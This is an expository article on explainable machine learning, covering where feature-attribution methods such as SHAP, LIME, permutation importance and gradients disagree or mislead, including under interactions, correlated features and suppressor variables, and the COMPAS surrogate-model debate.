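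How much explanations disagree depends more on which models are compared than on how many. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared the attributions of near-optimal models that differed only in some random part of their training. Varying the random starting weights produced fewer near-optimal models, but their attributions often differed markedly. Loosening the accuracy threshold admitted many more models but hardly changed how much the attributions agreed, particularly for images. An analyst with time for ten refits could therefore usefully vary the starting weights and the data sample and, given Thackshanaramana's results, include more than one type of model.

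Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models can share a mistake. Every good straight-line fit to $Y=X^2$ on [−1, 1] is nearly flat, so a hundred of them would all make $X$ look irrelevant. Adding a decision tree would break that agreement. But changing the model type can't make up for a missing variable. Without $X_2$, every accurate model will show $Y$ rising by about 1.8 per unit of $X_1$.

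**Bounds for missing variables.** Donnelly and colleagues try to account for missing variables by widening the Rashomon set. Suppose the missing variable is whether a loan applicant has a job. The true process then has two rules, one for people with jobs and one for people without. If the analyst can give an upper limit on the error each rule would have when applied to everybody, and searches a broad enough class of models, both rules must be among the models whose error is below that limit. The true importance of a feature must then lie within the range of importance values from those models, after the range is widened somewhat to allow for sampling error and differences between the two groups.

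To test the method on data where they knew the truth, they split each of four real data sets in half, gave each half outcomes from its own decision tree, and hid which half each case came from. The intervals contained the true importance at least 80% of the time, as intended, but only with all the corrections in place. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it used the correct error limit. In practice, the analyst has to guess that limit because it can't be determined from the data.

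The guess can change the conclusion, as it did for the FICO data. When Donnelly and colleagues considered only the recorded features, the outside agency's risk score was important to every near-optimal model, the best of which was wrong in 29% of cases. Once they raised the error limit to 32%, the range for the score's importance included zero. They infer that other features, such as income, could easily replace the score, and that banks could then give applicants more useful feedback. The calculation doesn't establish this, because a range that includes zero leaves open whether any such feature exists.

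## What is lost when an explanation is simpler than the model?

An explanation that is too simple to describe a model can be misleading even when the model is good. A list of feature scores is a small model of how the predictions behave, so it can have the wrong form, like a straight line fitted to a curve.

### Five descriptions of one product

Suppose an outcome is always the product of two independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ predicts it perfectly. Each feature's effect depends on the other's value. When $x_2$ is 2, increasing $x_1$ by 1 raises the prediction by 2, and when $x_2$ is −2, the same increase lowers it by 2.

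| Method | Result for each feature | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit around the origin | 0 | What straight-line trend do the predictions follow near (0, 0)? |
| Partial dependence plot | Flat line at 0 | How does the average prediction change if everybody gets the same value of this feature? |
| Gradient at (1, 1) | 1 | How fast does this prediction change if the feature moves very slightly? |
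| Shapley value at (1, 1) | 1/2 | What is the feature's share of the gap between this prediction and the average? |
| Permutation importance, in squared error | 2 | How much worse do the predictions get if we shuffle the feature? |

The linear fit gives zero because the covariance of $x_1$ with the product is $E[x_1^2]\,E[x_2]$, and $E[x_2]$ is 0. The partial dependence plot is flat for the same reason, since setting $x_1$ to any value $t$ gives an average prediction of $t\,E[x_2] = 0$. Each feature gets a Shapley value of 1/2 because revealing the first feature leaves the expected prediction at 0, revealing the second raises it to 1, and each feature comes second in half of the orders.

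All five results are correct, but readers make mistakes when they use one of them to answer a different question. A reader who concludes from the flat plot that $x_1$ is irrelevant has missed an interaction, because the positive and negative effects of $x_1$ cancel in the average. It is also wrong to infer from the Shapley value that the prediction would fall by 1/2 without $x_1$, since setting $x_1$ to its average lowers the prediction from 1 to 0.

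### How wide is a neighborhood?

For the same point, LIME's scores depend on the width $\sigma$ of the neighborhood. Suppose that LIME removes a feature by setting it to 0. There are four possible copies, and the prediction is 1 if both features remain and 0 otherwise. If LIME samples the four equally often and fits its weighted linear model without a penalty, the coefficient of each feature is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-1/\sigma^2}}$$

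With a very small width this is 1, the same as the gradient. At $\sigma=1$ it is about 0.73, and with a very large width it is 1/2, the same as the Shapley value. The model does not determine which width is right.

The width can change the sign of a score. The function $f(x)=x^3-3x$ decreases from $x=-1$ to $x=1$ and increases everywhere else. If we explain it at $x=0$ using normally distributed copies of the input with standard deviation $s$, the best straight line has slope $3s^2-3$. The slope is −2.97 for $s=0.1$, 0 for $s=1$ and +9 for $s=2$. A user who wants to know the effect of a tiny change needs the negative slope, because the positive one describes the trend over a wide range. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of such settings for researchers to report with their scores.

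### Saturation

Shrinking the neighborhood to a point gives the gradient, which can nearly vanish where the model is most certain. In a logistic regression that predicts a probability $p$, the gradient for a feature with weight $w$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i}=w\,p\,(1-p)$$

At $p=0.5$ the gradient is $0.25w$, and at $p=0.999$ it is about $0.001w$. The feature looks 250 times less important at the higher probability, although its weight is the same and it may be the reason that the probability is so high. This is called *saturation*. In this example the user can avoid it by explaining the weighted sum of the features instead of the probability, since the gradient of that sum is always $w$. Integrated gradients are the more general remedy.

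Saturation can also hide the importance of two features when either one is enough. Suppose that either of two symptoms is sufficient for a diagnosis, so that $f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)$, and a patient has both. The gradient is zero, and removing either symptom alone leaves the output at 1, so a test that removes features one at a time would give both a score of zero. Removing both lowers the output to 0. With (0, 0) as the reference point, each symptom has a Shapley value of 1/2. The scores are the same for the product at (1, 1), although an output of 1 requires both features there and only one here.

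Decision trees are an extreme case because a tree's output is constant within each of its regions, so its gradient is zero at practically every input (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*).

### A surrogate mistaken for the model

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores American defendants on their risk of committing another crime, and courts use its scores in bail and parole decisions. Its maker, Northpointe, has kept the exact formula secret, so journalists tried to find out from the scores alone whether the tool was biased. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression fitted to the scores of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The regression predicts whether a defendant scored medium or high rather than low, based on race, age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge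 and whether the person reoffended within two years.

The coefficient for being Black was 0.477. For a white man aged 25 to 45 with no prior offences, charged with a felony, who did not reoffend, the regression gives an 18% chance of a higher score. For a Black man who is otherwise the same, it gives 26%, which is 45% higher. In its main article, ProPublica reported the 45% and described the regression as a test that "isolated the effect of race".

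This regression is a surrogate for COMPAS. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs almost perfectly while using completely different features. Race correlates with age and criminal history in these data, so a surrogate may give weight to race even if COMPAS uses only the other two. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

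In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to recover part of the real formula. They plotted raw scores against age and looked at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no other risk factors. According to Northpointe's guide, the formula multiplies age by a fixed weight, so these lowest scores should lie on a straight line. Instead they lay on a curve, falling by about 0.056 points per year up to age 33 but by only 0.021 per year after 50.

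They then subtracted this age curve from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race. Including race hardly improved the predictions. With boosted decision trees, for example, it reduced the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506. They hypothesize that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

They criticize ProPublica for assuming a straight-line effect of age, but its published regression sorts people into three age bands. The bands have a similar problem, because the regression treats everyone between 25 and 45 alike, while the score on the reconstructed curve falls by about 0.8 points over that range. Black defendants in Broward County tend to be younger, so the race coefficient could absorb some of the missing age effect.

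"At most weakly" also allows for an effect that matters. A drop in error from 0.520 to 0.506 is roughly what a yes-or-no feature worth a quarter of a point would produce, if half of the defendants had it and it were unrelated to the other features. For someone under 33, a quarter of a point is equivalent to being about four years younger. Race may also stand in for parts of the questionnaire that Rudin and colleagues had no data on, such as work, schooling and drug use. They acknowledge that outsiders cannot verify their reconstruction. Northpointe later replied that its published formula was an informal description and that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker take this reply as a sign that they were right about age (*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, 2020).

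So the regression supports the claim that, among defendants who were similar on the recorded items, Black defendants got higher scores, but it can't show which part of the formula produced the difference. ProPublica's other main finding doesn't rely on a surrogate. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Rudin and colleagues dispute the meaning of that gap for other reasons. They argue that it ignores age and that a model based on age alone would be just as unfair by the same measure.

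### The impossibility theorems

A bank customer who sees a positive score for income may conclude that a higher income would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this inference can be no better than a guess. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties, and both SHAP and integrated gradients have them:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average (or baseline) prediction.
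- *Linearity*: if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's score is the one it would get for its own function alone.

They also assume that the model comes from a rich enough class. For any model in the class, there must be others that match it near the input but continue differently elsewhere as piecewise linear functions. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Finally, some of the background data must lie outside the range the user is asking about.

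A positive attribution does not imply that increasing the feature would raise the score. Consider two models that use only income and both give an applicant who earns $50,000 a score of 0.6. Between $45,000 and $55,000, the first model's score rises with income and the second's falls. We choose the predictions outside that range so that each model's average prediction is 0.4. Because income is the only feature, completeness gives it an attribution of +0.2 in both models, even though the correct advice to the applicant is opposite.

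Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference as a statistical test. Let *sensitivity* be the lowest probability of a correct answer among all models whose score rises with income, and *specificity* the lowest probability among all models whose score falls. For any rule that uses only the attributions,

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

A coin toss already achieves 0.5 + 0.5. The same limit applies when the user asks whether the model reacts to a feature at all, so a feature with a score of zero may still be relevant.

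SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that satisfying them doesn't make the scores a reliable guide to what the model does near an input. Sarpong and Commey summarize this work as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, which is a different claim.

The theorem describes the worst case, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead on models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular data sets and three image data sets, with ten neural networks for each. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, every method was near chance, but the test was about single pixels, whereas people usually read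 a saliency map by region.

Attributions remain reliable in some settings. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behavior exactly. If the question is about a small enough change to an input, the gradient gives the correct answer, but SHAP can still fail because its score depends on the model's predictions far from that input.

The guarantee for gradients holds only for small enough changes to the input, and the user doesn't know how small is small enough. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if, on a sample of other inputs, it rules out some model behavior that the prediction alone left possible. Gradients are uninformative if the user knows only that the model is differentiable, but become informative if the user also knows limits on how steep the model is and how fast its slope can change. SHAP scores are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited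 depth but informative once the depth has a known limit. In the uninformative cases, collecting any finite number of additional explanations does not help.

Ruling out behavior with certainty is a demanding standard, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some behavior improbable. They suggest reporting facts about the model's complexity along with the explanation. For example, a bank that uses a shallow tree could state the tree's depth.

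Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the question first and then putting it to the model directly. To find out whether a higher income would help the applicant, one can run the model at $51,000, $52,000 and so on. They calculate how many runs are enough to detect whether the model reacts to a feature. If the output can change by at most $L$ times the change in the input, then $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ detect a reaction of size $\varepsilon$ with probability

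$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\,\delta}\Big)^n$$

and never raise a false alarm. With $L=1$, a 5% change in the input and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a 92% chance of detection. The cost climbs steeply when several features may have to change together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, they put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. That is affordable for many models, but the same brute-force approach would be hopeless for every pixel of a photograph.

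### Replace the model or keep the tool?

Rudin concludes that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read. A surrogate that agrees with the black box 90% of the time misrepresents it in the other 10% of cases, and the user may not know which cases those are. If a surrogate always agreed with the black box, people could use the surrogate instead.

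Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate when the data has meaningful features, such as age or the number of prior offences. COMPAS, with its questionnaire of more than 130 items, predicts reoffending no better than a list of three rules. One such list, which Rudin and colleagues quote, predicts an arrest for men aged 19 or 20, for people aged 21 or 22 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance on a fixed data set. Being able to read the models brought larger gains, because it exposed errors in the data.

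Christoph Molnar, who led the study of interpretation pitfalls described earlier, takes the opposite view in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He accepts most of the criticisms as guidance for research but thinks that "explainability perfectionism" would leave practitioners with nothing to use. He argues that evidence that a method misleads in some scenario doesn't prove it does more harm than good. In his experience, different methods usually gave a fairly coherent picture of a model. For linear and additive models, SHAP values reproduce the model's own curves.

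That last point is true, but it concerns simple models, for which the theory is also most favorable. Molnar says that interpretation gets tricky once features interact. His experience of coherent results also conflicts with a comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, in which six methods ranked the features of the same prediction and the median correlation between their rankings was below 0.5. Molnar concedes that the net benefit on which his case depends is hard to measure, because that would take a representative sample of real applications and a definition of success.

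The two positions conflict less once the use is specified. For bail or credit decisions based on tabular data, Rudin has the better argument. If a readable model is equally accurate, using a black box with a surrogate adds a source of error and brings no benefit. Molnar's test makes more sense for a developer hunting a bug, because a misleading score wastes an hour of work, while a good one may reveal the fault. Even Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, grant that an explanation sometimes shows that a network misclassified an object because it relied on the wrong part of the image.

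Rudin's evidence is weaker for images, where she claims only that researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. A readable model also doesn't need a simpler surrogate to explain it, but it can still misrepresent the world, and even a linear model can give weight to a suppressor variable.

### Checking whether the description is too simple

The most direct check for LIME and similar methods is to measure how well the surrogate fits the model's predictions on the perturbed copies, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested. With $f=x^3-3x$, the straight line accounts for over 99.9% of the variance in the predictions at $s=0.1$, none of it at $s=1$ and 46% at $s=2$. A user who saw the last two figures would know not to rely on the slope. Reporting the error in units of the prediction also helps, because the line may explain little of the variance in a nearly constant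 model even when it is never far off. A good fit does not show that the surrogate uses the same features as the model, which was the difficulty with COMPAS.

**Individual curves.** An *individual conditional expectation* plot shows the curves that a partial dependence plot averages, one for each row of the data. For the product $x_1x_2$, each row's curve is a straight line whose slope is that row's $x_2$. If $x_2$ is positive as often as negative, about half of the lines rise and half fall, and the flat average runs through the middle. If a feature doesn't interact with any other, all of its curves are parallel.

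With many features, nobody can look at every plot, so analysts use a number. Friedman's *H-statistic* compares the joint partial dependence of two features with the sum of their separate ones, after centering each at zero:

$$H^2=\frac{\sum_i\big[\text{PD}_{12}(x_i)-\text{PD}_1(x_i)-\text{PD}_2(x_i)\big]^2}{\sum_i \text{PD}_{12}(x_i)^2}$$

The statistic is 0 for the exam model, where study and sleep add up, and 1 for the product. For $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$, with the same independent features as before, it is 1/3. It can miss interactions among three features. In the model $x_1x_2x_3$ with independent features of mean zero, the joint partial dependence of any pair is flat, so the statistic has no variation to measure.

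LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP draw random copies, so their scores vary from run to run. Suppose we fit a line to the product around the origin with 100 normally distributed copies. The true slope is 0, but the estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.17, so one run could easily show a modest effect and a second may well reverse its sign. With 10,000 copies the standard deviation falls to about 0.017, and every run gives a slope near zero. The results would then be consistent, but they would leave out everything the model does, so it is worth varying the neighborhood width as well as the random seed.

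## What goes wrong when input features depend on one another?

Real features seldom vary independently, and this causes two problems. An explainer that changes one feature alone may test the model on impossible cases, such as a 25-hour day. A model may also rely on a suppressor variable, which readers then mistake for a predictor of the outcome.

### Impossible inputs

Take two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, that both follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.95. Their values are nearly always close together, because the variance of the difference is only

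$$\mathrm{Var}(X_1-X_2)=1+1-2\times0.95=0.1$$

which gives a standard deviation of 0.32. If we shuffle the $X_2$ column, as permutation importance does, the shuffled values have no relation to $X_1$. The variance of the difference rises to 2 and its standard deviation to 1.41. In the original data, a gap larger than 0.95 (three standard deviations) occurs in about one row in 370. After shuffling, it occurs in half of the rows.

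Training hardly constrains the model on such rows. Suppose that the outcome equals $X_1$ and that the fitted model is slightly wrong:

$$f=X_1+0.5\,(X_1-X_2)$$

On real rows its squared error is 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, which is small compared with the outcome's variance of 1. On the shuffled rows the error is 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, twenty times as large. The permutation importance of $X_2$ is the difference, 0.475. The model does use $X_2$, so some credit is fair, but most of the score comes from combinations that almost never occur. (A model's owner can also exploit this freedom deliberately.)

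*Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives a starker example. If a model's inputs include each patient's sex and whether they are pregnant, shuffling the pregnancy values to test their importance means asking the model for predictions about pregnant men as often as about pregnant women. Hooker and Mentch later expanded the paper, with Zhou, into *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.

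Partial dependence plots and Shapley values can both suffer from *extrapolation*, the use of a model outside the range of its data. Molnar and colleagues point out that a partial dependence plot can extrapolate even when features are independent. If most incomes lie below $100,000 and a few lie above $10 million, an evenly spaced grid will put most of its points in the empty range between them. They add that extrapolation can be the right choice for an analyst who wants to know how the model reacts to inputs outside the data.

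### When correlation inflates importance

To see how much extrapolation matters, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that is a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Each feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With 2,000 cases and independent features, permutation importance ranked the features correctly for a linear model, a random forest and a neural network.

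They then gave the first two features a correlation of 0.9 and left the formula for the outcome unchanged. For the forest and the network, these two features now ranked above the three others that had the same weight, and often above the feature with a weight of 1.2. The order stayed correct for the linear model.

Correlation alone therefore does not cause the error. For a linear model fitted by least squares, the average permutation importance of a feature is twice its squared coefficient times its variance, regardless of how the features are correlated. A fitted plane continues in the same direction outside the data, and in this simulation the true relationship does too. Flexible models have no fixed linear form to determine their predictions there.

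A simpler simulation shows how a forest goes wrong. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, $x_2$ is irrelevant, and the two features have a correlation of 0.9. No training case combines a large $x_1$ with a small $x_2$, but every tree must still predict something for that combination. It averages the outcomes of some nearby training cases, which may be ones where both features are large or ones where both are small. If the shuffle gives a small $x_2$ to a case with a large $x_1$, some trees will therefore predict an outcome that fits a small $x_1$. This changes the prediction a lot, so $x_2$ looks important. Neural networks have a different weakness. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data, the networks' predictions varied much more away from the data than close to it.

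Their alternatives avoid querying a model where it has no data. The analyst can drop or shuffle a feature and then train a new model on the changed data. Another method, *conditional permutation*, requires no retraining and replaces the feature's values with random ones that are plausible given the other features. In the simulation with ten features, all three methods gave the same order of importance.

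They also gave the correlated features much lower scores, because each feature now gets credit only for what the others can't supply. If the outcome is $X_1+X_2$ and the correlation is 0.95, the part of $X_2$ that $X_1$ can't predict has a variance of

$$1-0.95^2=0.0975$$

Dropping either $X_1$ or $X_2$ and refitting raises the squared error by just 0.0975, or 2.5% of the outcome's variance of 3.9. The model needs at least one of them, because it has no other features to predict from, but a reader could conclude from these small increases that neither matters. Hooker and Mentch say the most reliable diagnostic they know of for this effect is to remove features in pairs and refit.

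They also compared the methods on real data, using a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important by the forest's usual permutation measure but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. Season and month carry much of the same information as temperature, so retraining would have lowered its score even without any extrapolation. The drop therefore doesn't show how much of the first score came from extrapolation.

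### Shuffling without leaving the data

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose three ways to stay close to the real data. The simplest to follow builds on conditional permutation:

1. Convert each feature to normal scores, so that its lowest value becomes the lowest value of a standard normal sample, and so on up to the highest.
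2. Predict the feature of interest from all the others and record what is left over in each row.
3. Shuffle these leftovers among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

For the two features above, the best prediction of $X_1$ is $0.95X_2$, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.31. After the shuffle, the difference between the new $X_1$ and $X_2$ still has a standard deviation of 0.32, as in the real data. The first and last steps keep new values inside the feature's observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features have a *Gaussian copula*, meaning that their normal scores follow a joint normal distribution.

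Their second method replaces the shuffled values with *knockoffs*, artificial features designed to have the same dependence as the originals. It uses the same conversion to normal scores, and its proof needs the same assumption.

The third method is modeled on *accumulated local effects* (ALE) plots. An ALE plot divides a feature's range into narrow intervals. For the rows in each interval, it compares the model's predictions at the interval's two ends, then adds up the average differences along the range. Each row's feature value changes only slightly, so the model rarely has to extrapolate. Borgonovo and colleagues turn these small differences into two importance scores.

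They tested all three remedies on Hooker and Mentch's ten features. By their standard, which counts only a feature's unique contribution, the true importance of each of the first two features falls from 0.167 to 0.033 as their correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Ordinary shuffling left both scores near 0.167 for the linear model and the neural network, and raised them for the random forest. The first two remedies came close to 0.033 for the linear model and the network, with more variation for the forest. The scores based on ALE plots did not come close, and one of them rated the two correlated features as highly as the independent features with the same weight.

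The test data had a Gaussian copula, which suits the two successful methods. The standard for judging the scores is also a choice, because the linear model's score of 0.167 correctly measures how much its error grows when a feature with a weight of 1 becomes noise. Only the extra inflation in the forest's score is clearly an extrapolation error.

A second test used the Boston housing data, which has 506 entries and 13 features. A linear regression that included products of pairs of features explained 92% of the variance in test prices. Shuffling one column, the share of land zoned for large lots, increased the squared error by about 220. The variance of the prices is only 84, so the model's predictions on the shuffled rows were much worse than always predicting the average price. The column's importance was about 0.72 with the first remedy and 54 with knockoffs. Both methods aim to keep the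 altered rows consistent with the data, yet their results differ by a factor of 75. An analyst who has only one of these results should not treat it as the column's true importance.

SHAP gave odd results for the same regression. For one entry with a price of $8,800, which the model predicted to be $6,000, SHAP gave the local tax rate a score of $448,000. It calculated this score by combining feature values that don't occur together, and the model predicted prices around minus $1 million for some of these combinations.

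Extrapolation barely affected the random forest trained on the housing data, although it affected forests the most in the simulation. A forest averages prices from its training data, so it can't predict a negative price, while a model that multiplies two features can make predictions that grow without limit. But when the outcome depends on only one of two correlated features, a forest may confuse the two in regions without training data, so it's still necessary to check for extrapolation whichever model is used.

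### Marginal and conditional sampling

SHAP can fill in unknown features by *marginal* (interventional) sampling, which ignores the known values, or by *conditional* sampling, which takes them into account. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes marginal sampling as the most common of the methods that sample outside the data distribution. Researchers often call conditional Shapley values "on-manifold", meaning that the samples stay on the surface or region where real data lie.

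In census data, marginal sampling can produce a person who has never married but whose relationship to the householder is "husband", an example from *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019). Conditional sampling avoids this, but it is hard to do. With dozens of features, there may be no other case that shares the known values, so the analyst must train another model to estimate the missing ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) noted that no existing method did this well for general data and set out to provide one. The extra model can also introduce errors. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) found that one way of learning to generate the samples is not guaranteed to preserve the known values.

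Conditional sampling can also give credit to a feature the model never uses. Let the model be $f=X_1$, with $X_2$ recorded but ignored, and let both features be standard normal with correlation $\rho$. If only $X_2$ is known, the expected prediction is $\rho x_2$, since $X_2$ helps to guess $X_1$. Once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_2=\tfrac12\,\rho x_2,\qquad \phi_1=x_1-\tfrac12\,\rho x_2$$

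With a correlation of 0.95 and both features at 2, $X_2$ gets 0.95 and $X_1$ gets 1.05. Marginal sampling gives 0 and 2.

Rozenfeld (2024), in *On Model Extrapolation in Marginal Shapley Values*, considers the conditional approach fundamentally flawed because it implicitly assumes causal relations. Crediting $X_2$ would make sense if it influenced $X_1$, for example, but a correlation doesn't show that it does. Rozenfeld accepts that marginal sampling extrapolates and proposes a version that doesn't.

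But people may sometimes want to credit an unused feature. In 2019, women appeared to get lower credit limits on the Apple Card than men with similar profiles, although gender was not an input to the model. *Explainability in machine learning*, a post by Cickovic and Serafino on the Bank of England's staff blog, cites this as an outcome that attribution methods struggle to explain. The marginal score for gender would be exactly zero. If an analyst added gender as an unused column, conditional scores could show that the limits were related to gender through other features, but not whether gender caused the difference.

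In *Disentangled Feature Importance*, Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026) make a similar distinction for whole-model scores. They prove that, for squared error, refitting without a feature and conditional permutation measure the same quantity, which is what the feature adds to the others. This is useful for deciding which features to collect. To describe how correlated features share a signal, they instead transform the features into independent ones, measure the importance of those and distribute it back to the originals. In the linear case with normally distributed features, their scores match a classical way of dividing up the explained variance.

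The table compares these measures for $f=X_1$ with a correlation of 0.95, when the outcome is also exactly $X_1$.

| Measure | $X_1$ | $X_2$ | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2 | 0 | Extra squared error when the column turns into noise |
| Refitting without the feature | 0.0975 | 0 | Information that the other feature can't supply |
| Marginal Shapley value at (2, 2) | 2 | 0 | Use of the feature in the formula |
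| Conditional Shapley value at (2, 2) | 1.05 | 0.95 | Information about the prediction, shared between the features |
| Disentangled importance | 0.55 | 0.45 | Share of the explained variance, allowing for overlap |

An auditor checking whether a bank's formula contains a forbidden feature needs the scores of zero. An auditor checking whether the bank's decisions vary with that feature needs one of the last two rows. Marginal scores are the better default for questions about the formula itself, as long as the analyst checks for extrapolation.

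### Suppressor variables

So far $X_2$ has been a near copy of $X_1$. A suppressor variable is stranger, because it is unrelated to the outcome and a good model still needs it. Stefan Haufe and colleagues introduced the following example in 2014. The outcome $Y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and there are two measurements:

$$X_1=Y+N_1,\qquad X_2=N_2$$

$N_1$ and $N_2$ are normally distributed noise, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. $X_2$ contains no information about $Y$, so a model that uses only $X_2$ is right half the time. The best rule for a model that uses only $X_1$ is to predict that $Y$ has the same sign as $X_1$, which is right 84.1% of the time.

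With both measurements, a model can estimate the noise in $X_1$ from $X_2$ and subtract it. The best linear weights are proportional to (1, −0.8):

$$X_1-0.8X_2=Y+(N_1-0.8N_2)$$

The remaining noise has a variance of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or a standard deviation of 0.6 instead of 1, and accuracy rises to 95.2%. Seismologists and sound engineers use the same method when they record background noise separately so they can remove it.

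*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible medical example, a hypothetical disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a model should use age to judge whether a reading is unusually high. An explainer may then list age as an important feature, and a doctor may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease.

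*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) works out which explainers assign importance to $X_2$. The table gives results for the main explainers on the model $X_1-0.8X_2$, using a person with $X_1=2$ and $X_2=1$ for methods that explain a single case.

| Method | $X_1$ | $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, and LIME up to a common factor | 1 | −0.8 |
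| SHAP with marginal sampling | 2 | −0.8 |
| SHAP with conditional sampling | 1.27 | −0.07 |
| Integrated gradients from (0, 0) | 2 | −0.8 |
| Partial dependence plot (slope) | 1 | −0.8 |
| Permutation importance, in squared error | 3.28 | 1.28 |
| Average prediction among cases with the same value of the feature | Rises overall | Flat |
| Covariance of the feature with the prediction | 1.36 | 0 |

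Only the methods in the last two rows give $X_2$ no importance. Both use the correlations in the data, while most of the others use the model's weights or break those correlations. Conditional SHAP uses the correlations too, but it still gives $X_2$ some importance, and the amount also depends on the value of $X_1$.

Keeping only the highest-ranked features doesn't solve the problem, because an irrelevant feature can rank highest. If the noise in $X_1$ had a standard deviation of 3, the best weight for the irrelevant feature $X_2$ would be −2.4, which is larger in magnitude than the weight for $X_1$.

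Counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change to an input that would reverse the decision, can also mislead. For the person at (2, 1), the nearest point on the decision boundary is about (1.27, 1.59), so the recommended change is to lower $X_1$ by 0.73 and raise $X_2$ by 0.59. This would change the model's output, but changing either measurement would not affect $Y$.

### The correction and its limits

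Haufe's 2014 correction is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the features. Including the variation that comes from $Y$, the variance of $X_1$ is 2, the variance of $X_2$ is 1 and their covariance is 0.8:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.36\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

The result is each feature's covariance with the model's output, which Haufe calls an *activation pattern*. The pattern is zero for $X_2$ because the model subtracts everything that covaries with $X_2$ from its output.

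The correction makes the explanation less about the model and more about the world. For the model $f=X_1$, when $X_1$ and $X_2$ have a correlation of 0.95, it gives $X_2$ a score of 0.95 even though the model doesn't use $X_2$. The corrected scores therefore can't show which features a model uses.

The correction is also hard to extend to nonlinear models. Covariance measures only linear association, so in the earlier example $f=x_1x_2$ the correction would remove both features. If the outcome is only the sign of the product, and the features are symmetric around zero, each feature on its own is statistically independent of the outcome. Haufe and colleagues require an important feature to be statistically associated with the outcome. Applied to single features, this rule would exclude both features in such an interaction. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that nonlinear problems still need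 a clear definition of importance.

In *Correcting misinterpretations of additive models*, Clark, Wilming and colleagues (2025) offer an extension called PatternGAM for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature. PatternGAM uses the covariance between each curve's height and the model's total. In a model of hospital mortality, they found one feature that the model used despite its being uninformative by itself, and another that was somewhat informative but used in the opposite direction. A reader of the original curves could have taken either feature for a risk factor or a protective one.

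In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) handle general models by correcting the explanation separately around each input. Their method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear surrogate around the input, as LIME does. It then measures how each feature varies with the surrogate's output across real training cases near the input.

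They tested PatternLocal on artificial images of simple block shapes against a noisy background. In some images they smoothed the noise, so that a model could use background pixels to remove noise from the shapes. When the class depended on a combination of two shapes, or when the shapes moved around, PatternLocal placed importance much closer to the true shapes than other explainers did. With moving shapes and smoothed noise, however, it did no better than simple edge-detection filters, which ignore the model. They tuned every method's settings against the known correct answers, which makes the comparison fair, but a user with real images has no such answers.

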